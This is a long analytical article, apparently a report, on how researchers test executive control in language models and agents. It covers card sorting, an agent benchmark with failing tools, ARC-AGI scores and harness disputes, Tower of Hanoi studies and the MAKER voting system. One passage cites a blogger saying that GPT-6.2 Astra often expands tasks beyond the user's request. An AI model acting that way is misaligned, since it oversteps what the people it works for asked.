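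Size did not help in the same way with 2-back. The large models still gave false alarms on ordinary letters about 35 percentage points more often than people, although this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only nine models. The only models that beat people at telling matches from lures were the three that wrote out their reasoning before answering, the largest of which had 14 billion weights. Three models are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that the other models may have failed more because they answered at once than because they lacked capacity.

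The panel contained no closed models, so it left out the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No one gave the text versions of the tests to people, so the differences between people and models combine the effect of being a machine with the effect of taking a different test. Hou and colleagues also did not check whether the tests were in the models' training data. Prior exposure could have raised the models' scores but is unlikely to explain their failures.

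They also sorted the 13 tests into the usual psychological groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and checked whether a model's scores on some tests in a group helped predict its scores on the others. These groups were not reliably better than random ones, since about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes predicted at least as well. An employer may therefore learn little from a good Stroop score about how a model will do on other tests in the same group. Testing the particular kind of control that the job requires would be safer.

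### Card sorting against students

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got different results in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave a 64-round card-sorting task to 120 students in Xi'an, who were paid according to their scores, and to five models released between mid-2024 and April 2025. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the models made significantly more correct matches than the students, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as the students.

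Most of the students' errors had nothing to do with the previous rule, while all the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors. Even a perfect player usually makes one perseverative error at each change, because the failure of the old rule is the only sign that it has changed. A player who makes few other mistakes will therefore have mostly perseverative errors, so a high share of them does not necessarily indicate rigidity. The students' scattered errors suggest that some of the models' lead came from steady attention.

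Li and colleagues took more care than most to make the comparison fair. They gave students and models the same instructions, and disguised the test as a game about matching items to treasure chests so that the models could not rely as easily on descriptions of the original. They also tried 15 variations in wording and settings on one model, GPT-4o, and its pattern of errors stayed the same.

Each model got a written record of every earlier round, including the reasons it had given for its choices. According to the paper, the students' screens showed the current choice and then their score. If the students had to remember the earlier rounds, the models had an advantage in memory. The students and models were also told that the rule changed periodically and that error messages meant it was time to adjust, so both had less to notice for themselves.

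### What happens when people see the record too

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, measured the effect of having a full record of earlier moves and feedback. Their test battery, NeuroCognition, includes card sorting in text and in pictures. Eleven young adults did the card sorting twice, once from memory and once with the record. The ten models tested always had the record.

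For each rule, a player needs five correct answers in a row, and the score is five divided by the number of guesses this takes. Someone who guesses wrong once and then gets five right scores 5/6, or 0.83. Two wrong guesses give 5/7, or 0.71. An unfinished rule scores zero, and the final score is the average over all the rules. Since a change of rule normally leads to at least one wrong guess, an average much above 0.83 requires some luck.

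| Version | People from memory | People with record | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, three possible rules | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.804 | 0.841 |
| Text, four possible rules | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.825 |
| Pictures, three possible rules | 0.786 | 0.855 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.107 |
| Pictures, four possible rules | 0.737 | 0.813 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.077 |

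In all four versions, GPT-5 scored higher than people working from memory and lower than people who could look back at the record. The gaps and the groups are too small to say whether GPT-5 or people did better. But a researcher could report either side as the winner by choosing whether to let people see the record.

Pictures had a much larger effect on some models. Grok 4.1 Fast matched people in text but failed almost completely with pictures, although the logic was the same. Its text score shows that it could change rules, so with pictures it may have struggled to read the cards rather than to change rules.

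Another test in the battery measures spatial working memory. Players look for tokens hidden in boxes and lose points for reopening a box they should know is empty. People blamed most of their mistakes on forgetting, and their average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981 when they could see a record of the game so far. Some models made avoidable moves even with the whole record, particularly with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.631 on the hard picture version but 0.989 when the researchers added text describing the same situation.

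Haznitrama and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Guangfu Hao, Frederic Alexandre and Shan Yu as finding above-human flexibility on card sorting. That paper's title claims only that visual language models show "human-level cognitive flexibility".

### Why the results differ

The card-sorting studies do not contradict CogBattery, because CogBattery did not include card sorting. Its Stroop task tests whether a model can follow a known rule when a wrong answer is tempting, while card sorting tests whether it can find a new rule from feedback. The studies of executive functions in students found that these abilities are only moderately related even in people.

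The studies also tested different models. Li and colleagues tested five well-known models, four of them closed, and the highest scores in NeuroCognition came mostly from closed models. CogBattery's 54 models were all open-weight, and many were small. Their average score describes the group as a whole, so someone choosing a system for a job would want that system's own score.

The studies also differ in whether the models could reason in writing. Li and colleagues asked for a reason before each choice, and Haznitrama and colleagues allowed thousands of words of reasoning per turn. In CogBattery, 51 of the 54 models had to answer immediately. A model can use written reasoning to carry a change of rule forward to its next answer, but written reasoning is not enough by itself. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model, reasoned before each answer in NeuroCognition and scored only 0.230 on the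 easier text version of card sorting. Once feedback had ruled out at least one rule, it returned to a rejected rule on 73% of turns.

In all the card-sorting experiments for which the instructions are known, the researchers also warned players that the rule might change. These studies show at most that people had no measurable advantage over the best models of 2025 on short, familiar puzzles with clear feedback and a warning. They provide much less evidence about noticing an unannounced change in a job where a failure could have several causes.

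### When a tool stops working without warning

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to a task closer to real work. It tests agents, which are language models in a harness that lets them take actions. Each agent arranges meetings and has three groups of tools for finding a free time. The tools are all described as doing the same job, but only one group works at any moment, and the others return a failure message with no details.

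Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Each run then splits into three copies with the same history. In one copy group A starts working again, in another group B carries on, and in the third group C works for the first time. The copies split again 25 turns later. The unchanged copy is a control, so Ye can tell the effect of a change from an agent's ordinary drift. Nothing in the instructions or tool descriptions reveals a change.

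After each change, Ye measures the share of the agent's calls for a free time that go to the working group. The score for a whole run is the product of these shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Here s₁ is the share after the first change point, s₂ is the share after the next, and K is the number of change points. If 80% of calls go to the working group after one change and 50% after another, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying makes the score strict, since one bad stretch lowers the score for the whole run. Runs with more change points also score lower even if the agent does equally well after each one. Three shares of 0.5 give 0.125, compared with 0.25 for two.

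An agent can score low and still finish its tasks. Suppose it calls one tool from every group on every turn. It always reaches the working group and can finish every task, but only a third of its calls go to that group, so it scores 0.11 after two changes. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this. When group C first took over after group B, only 25% of its calls went to the working group, yet it completed 87% of its turns. The wasted calls could add time and expense.

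Other models had a more serious problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro often settled on one group early and stayed with it. In one run, a user wanted a meeting on a Tuesday morning. The agent tried two tools from group A, noted that everything had failed, took an afternoon time from a tool meant for comparing time zones, and drafted the email. It kept using group A for the next 24 turns. In one MiMo V2.5 run, the agent responded to the change by making more calls to groups A and B, and never tried group C.

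### The effect of one added instruction

Ye then added a short instruction to the agents' prompts to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn. The table gives the average score before and after. It also gives the share of turns in which the agent left out group C altogether when C was the working group. C had not worked in the first 40 turns.

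| Model | Score before | Score after | Working group left out, before | Working group left out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could change tools reliably, but their first scores understated this ability, a practical example of the gap between competence and performance. However, GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 exaggerates how much better it became at adapting. The instruction was to stop mixing groups, and the score penalises mixing. The share of turns that left out the working group fell from 18% to 0%, which is a better measure of how much GPT-5.5 improved at finding that group.

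The instruction barely helped the two weaker models. The test can't show whether they lack the ability or have it but need a different prompt or further training. In a small number of extra runs without the added instruction, Ye replaced the bare failure message with one saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable. The scores of the stronger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hardly changed.

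The instruction also matters to claims about human control because a person wrote it. It includes the strategy that the test was meant to detect, which is to treat a failure as a reason to switch. An agent that follows the instruction shows that it can carry out this strategy, but not that it would choose the strategy unprompted. The difference may be small in practice, because a firm can write the instruction once and reuse it in every later job. It matters more when nobody has foreseen what kind of change will occur.

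Ye did not test any people, so the results cannot show whether people are better or worse at this task. A perfect score of 1 is not a human baseline, and even an ideal player would normally need at least one failed call to discover a change. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that people, too, often keep using a method they have learned for a type of problem when an easier one is available.

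To find out whether people or machines do better, researchers could give experienced office staff the same tools, failure messages and number of meetings to arrange. Half of the staff could get the added instruction, to see whether it helps people as much as it helped GPT-5.5. The researchers should report completed tasks separately from wasted calls, because a person who tries every tool each time might score as badly as GPT-5.5 did and still arrange all the meetings.

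## Testing the discovery of unfamiliar rules

The rules in card-sorting tests are so well known that a model may only need to work out which familiar one applies. Unfamiliar rules are a better test of whether a person or machine can discover a rule, because neither can recall one it has never seen. The bookkeeper already knew how to recognise swapped digits, but if a new program corrupts her figures in a way no one has seen before, she has to find the pattern in the figures themselves.

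In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet uses this difference to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's priors (what it knows or assumes from the start), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. If two clerks both book 95% of refunds correctly in new software, one after five examples and the other after five thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently, unless she had already used the same software at another firm. Chollet argues that unlimited priors or practice can produce a system that is highly skilled but barely able to generalise.

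### A puzzle solved step by step

Chollet published a set of puzzles alongside the definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he later co-founded, now calls them ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but those in this invented puzzle have only one row.

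| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, blue, blue, black, red | red, red, red, black, black |
| Example 2 | green, black, yellow, yellow, yellow | black, black, green, green, green |
| Test | yellow, black, black, red, red | ? |

In both examples, a bar takes the colour of a lone cell, and the cell disappears. The first example alone might suggest that blue becomes red and red becomes black, or that the bar takes the colour of the cell at the right-hand end. Neither rule explains the second example, which contains no blue or red and has its lone cell at the left-hand end. Applying the rule that fits both examples to the test row gives black, black, black, yellow, yellow. The solver also has to judge that length doesn't matter, because the bars in the examples are three cells long and the test bar is only two.

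The puzzle requires almost no knowledge beyond the idea that neighbouring cells of the same colour form an object. But it requires some high-level logical control, because the solver has to notice that a rule has failed and replace it.

### The two sets of grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 was meant to isolate this ability to infer a new rule from very few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version of ARC is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Machines did badly on the first version for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the newest version, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entries reached 53.5%, helped by further training on each new puzzle's examples. Language models that answered at once still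 did poorly, and the breakthrough came with models that reason in writing before they answer. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 in the first set. ARC Prize tested it on more than 400 people. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, reports that they averaged 60% and that each puzzle was solved by at least two of them within two attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in spring 2025, and the best competition entry that year reached 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9%, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026.

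The human average of 60% is compatible with the claim that people can solve every puzzle. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will succeed more than 99% of the time. A machine that scores 95% is well ahead of the average tester but may not be ahead of the best one. It is also unclear which people the average represents. The forum post calls them typical humans off the street, while *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says ARC Prize seems to have described them elsewhere as "STEM Professionals".

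These puzzles may also no longer be so unfamiliar to models. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt does not say which colour each number stands for. Yet when Google's Gemini 3 reasoned about one puzzle, it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the standard ARC colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The model could not have memorised the private answers that way, but a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The model may then be familiar with the types of rule in the test, even if each specific rule is new.

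### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether a system can find out for itself what it is supposed to do. The test consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to discover what the keys do, which object they control and how to win. One public game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to work out without instructions. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

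The score compares the number of actions a machine takes with the number people took. As *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for such games, gives the official formula, the score for each completed level is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the machine took, and *h* is the median number among people who completed that level the first time they played. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum score for a level.

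Suppose a machine completes four of the five levels in an invented game. Later levels count for more, and the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

| Level | Median person's actions | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped) | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 5 |

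The weighted scores add up to 1.00 + 2.30 + 0.75 + 2.56 = 6.61. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 44%. A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. That share is 10/15 (67%) here, so the cap doesn't change the score.

Because the ratio of human to machine actions is squared, a machine that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%, the same as one that matches people on a quarter of the games and fails the rest completely. So a low score does not by itself show that a machine failed to discover the rules.

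The score ignores how long the machine reasons between actions, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. People did have a time limit. ARC Prize asked them to finish each game within 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game each side needs, which is close to Chollet's definition, but not how much thought each side puts into using that experience.

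### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Chollet wrote on the forum Hacker News, under the name Francois, that many of them were unemployed or under-employed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize describes the resulting benchmark as 100% solvable by humans.

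People often fail to complete ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People completed the whole game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% under the formula used to score machines.

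The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for machines "basically p-hacking", partly because the human baseline comes only from people who succeeded. The charge of p-hacking is too harsh, since ARC Prize published its selection rule and released the public games' records, but the criticism of the baseline is right. A score of 100% represents the median successful player on every level, and few of the actual testers would reach it. The machines' low scores in March therefore overstated how far they were behind ordinary people, although a score below 1% is a failure by any standard.

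### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Soon after the release, ARC Prize changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player, because one lucky run could distort the old baseline. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. These changes added about half a percentage point to scores. On the new scale, the best model at the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

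Claude Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a change to the standard prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information from one turn to the next. The change makes the earliest scores slightly less comparable with the later ones, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because the original prompt already told models that their whole reply would be carried over.

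Researchers disagree about what the failures revealed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November 2026, argues that performance depends on perception, not planning. If so, some low scores may have reflected trouble seeing the objects in a grid of numbers, much as Grok 4.1 Fast could sort cards described in text but not cards shown in pictures. ARC Prize had argued the opposite in its paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game alone and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, so it could evidently read that game's grid well enough. It scored 0% on another game with or without the harness, and perception could still have been the obstacle there.

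### Does the harness count as part of the machine?

The largest dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about what information a model may keep as it plays. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model could finish a full-length Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame much of the low score on ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

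Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up for every company's models to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

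When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models.

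| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and many others had published between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

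ARC Prize has good reasons for reporting the Standard score. A shared interface lets people compare models from different companies. A harness can also contain its designers' understanding of the games, in which case the score partly measures that understanding. Such help can also transfer badly from one game to another, as the Duke harness showed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers have no access to the adapter used for Astra. ARC Prize also believes that a future machine with general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

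The objection about designers' knowledge is much weaker against the adapter than against the Duke harness. The adapter preserves reasoning and summarises old text, which are general methods that OpenAI uses for ordinary work in its products. Neither gives the model any information about mazes or guards.

The comparison with people also favours the adapter. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thinking between moves. The Standard harness gives a model a notepad but takes away most of its memory of its earlier thinking. This is rather like replacing the bookkeeper after every entry with a colleague who has only the ledger and her handover note. If she forgot to write down that she had ruled out swapped digits, her colleague might look for them again.

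People at work have notepads. In the card-sorting experiment by Haznitrama and colleagues, people did better when they could see a record of their earlier moves, and they might also need fewer actions in these games if they could take notes. An equal comparison would give both people and machines their own memory and a notepad. Letting the machine write and run programs would give it more than that. ARC Prize also tried this with Astra, which built tools for individual games, such as a maze solver, but ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

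The adapter score is more useful for choosing a system for a job, because the firm would use the model with its memory features on. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. It also reveals a weakness in control that the adapter hides, since Astra often failed to write down what it would need later.

### Results since September

In ARC Prize's table of results, GPT-6.2 scored 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The table does not give the harness for each score, and it lists Astra at its adapter result, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the 62.7%. Other new models scored far lower, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.55% in the same month. The best machines can therefore discover unfamiliar rules, but not all language models can.

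At maximum effort, Astra with the adapter also took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Even if only two in five attempts succeeded, as on the public games, each solved game would cost about $35.

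Scores are now so high that the test can no longer show much difference between the leading models. ARC Prize said in September that it was still exploring what its next benchmark should measure, including open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. Humanity's First Exam, which Google launched in November, instead tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time, even when the wording changes slightly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes the exam's 544 elementary questions. Such a test could find errors in applying easy rules, which a machine might still make after discovering a difficult one.

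### Control outside the puzzles

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a machine can explore an unfamiliar system, infer its rules and goal, and change its plan when a guess is wrong. This counts heavily against the claim that machines can only repeat rules they have already seen. The scores cannot rule out that the private games resemble games developers have used for training, but even then a model would have to work out the particular rules of each new game.

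*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of competing definitions of general intelligence, warns that tests based on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize says that its games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that Astra's result does not show general intelligence. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and completing a level confirms that the player has found the goal. The bookkeeper may get no such confirmation, since her columns can agree because two errors cancel out. A supplier may also change its invoices while she is still working out the old pattern.

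The games also test only part of goal-setting. ARC Prize lists it among the abilities it measures, but its designers decide what counts as winning, and the standard prompt tells the model to win. The model has to discover the goal they set, but it doesn't have to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

Physical tasks add other difficulties. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a November test in which nine language models directed a simulated robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models failed mainly at grasping objects, so the result is weak evidence of how well they can choose or revise a plan. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, changing the control software but not the model raised Astra's success from five attempts in ten to all ten.

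Office work can expose a failure closer to high-level logical control. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted, and often expands the task beyond the request. This is one writer's assessment rather than a controlled test, but a model with this weakness could still get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, because the goal there never depends on what another person meant.

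## Testing planning and control over long tasks

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, many long tasks give no feedback on progress along the way, and one early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. Long tasks therefore test several parts of high-level logical control together: keeping to the goal, ordering steps correctly, and catching errors before they spread. Researchers measure length by counting the steps in a puzzle or by timing a skilled person doing the same work.

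### How errors compound

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

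If a solver has the same small chance of error on every move, and any error ruins the attempt, we can calculate its chance of success as in LeCun's argument about long answers, with moves in place of fragments of text.

| Discs | Moves | Finishes, at 1 error in 1,000 | Finishes, at 1 in 10,000 | Finishes, at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 99.9% |
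| 15 | 32,767 | Almost never | 4% | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Almost never | Almost never | 35% |

A solver that is 99.9% accurate per move would score very well on most tests, yet it fails at ten discs more often than it succeeds. These figures assume that the solver never repairs an error. On a long task, catching mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. A solver that errs once in 1,000 moves but repairs nine in ten of its errors can do as well as one that errs once in 10,000 and repairs none.

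### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that models which reason in writing fail completely once a puzzle is long enough. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces across a single empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Adding pieces or people makes each puzzle harder without changing its rules.

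The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. They also compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that answered without reasoning first. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning helped on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

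In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs and none with nine. The difficulty did not depend only on the number of moves. Claude almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. In that puzzle, it usually broke a rule after about four moves.

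Two other results are more directly relevant to control. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it was well below its output limit. When the researchers put a complete procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as without it. Following a procedure should be easier than finding one, so this looks like a failure to apply a known rule consistently over many steps.

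Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity, and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". The first conclusion describes what they saw in these puzzles, but a test of five models from early 2025 cannot support the second, which is a prediction about future machines.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

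The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), faults the design of the tests. Lawsen credits most of the paper to Anthropic's Claude Opus. One objection is that a list of moves may be too long for a model to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to a puzzle with 12 or 13 discs.

That limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests instead that models choose to stop early. Someone repeating the experiment had seen a model write that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

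In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models had usually made an illegal move long before the end. With eight discs, the first error came around move 40 of 255. A model that had only cut its answer short would have left a correct but incomplete list, so early stopping may explain some of the failures, but not these. The researchers also removed the towers of more than 12 discs, where the objection about the output limit was fair.

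Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and that the original study marked models as wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues now use only the cases with fewer than six pairs. This doesn't change their main result, because the models were already failing with three pairs.

The third objection is harder to settle. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out a long chain of steps.

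Both sides have a point. Writing a program is a good way to plan 32,767 routine moves, and an employer would prefer it to a handwritten list. But many long jobs have no ready-made program. The bookkeeper cannot write one in advance that finds every kind of error, so she has to keep track of where she is.

Shojaee and colleagues report no human baseline for the puzzles. Most people asked to list 255 moves without pegs, discs or paper would probably make a mistake too. The study shows that certain models were unreliable at long sequences, but not whether people are any better under the same conditions.

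### A million moves without an error

Five months later, a group at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin completed the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Their system, called MAKER, did not ask the model for the whole solution. It worked one move at a time:

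1. The program gives a fresh copy of the model a recipe for the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The program discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. The program keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next copy.

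Voting works because random errors rarely agree. If the model is right with probability *p*, and the right answer competes with only one wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, taking the first answer every time would almost certainly lead to a mistake somewhere in a million-move run. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows very slowly as runs get longer, and so does the number of answers needed per move.

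The formula assumes that errors on the same step are independent. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. Errors were not fully independent in the full run, where one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers helped, because correlated errors tended to occur in those answers.

The error rate on single moves stayed about the same as the researchers added discs. In the Apple study, by contrast, Claude sometimes failed before move 50 of a 12-disc puzzle but got past move 100 with ten discs. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the results suggest that the individual moves were easy and that much of the difficulty in the Apple study came from keeping track of a long sequence of moves within one context.

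### Who was in control of the discs?

In MAKER, the control lay mostly in the procedure. People decided what counted as one step, what information to pass on and when to reject an answer. The program tracked progress, stored the goal and caught errors. The model only had to apply a rule correctly to one position at a time, without tracking whether it was at move 10 or move 900,000.

The recipe is a partial exception because, although people put it in the prompt, it was the one models most often suggested when asked to solve the puzzle without help. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, or coming up with a plan, from execution, and they claim success only for execution. They also describe an early version in which models split up multiplication problems themselves, voting on how to do it. The results were promising, but multiplication is easy to divide into parts.

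People rely on procedures too, so it would be unfair to dismiss MAKER for relying on one. Bookkeepers record every transaction twice so that errors show up, and some firms require a second signature on large payments. Following such procedures doesn't mean that a bookkeeper lacks control. But she can also decide that a procedure is failing and replace it, while MAKER had no way to detect a wrong recipe.

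Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model usually books refunds the old way, asking it a hundred times will produce a large majority for that mistake. MAKER refutes the claim that systems built on language models must break down on long tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can plan one.

### Measuring length in human time

The most widely quoted measure of AI performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon is not the time the model itself takes, which is usually several times shorter on the tasks it completes.

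A typical long task in METR's tests resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This is much closer to the bookkeeper's search than moving discs is. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task.

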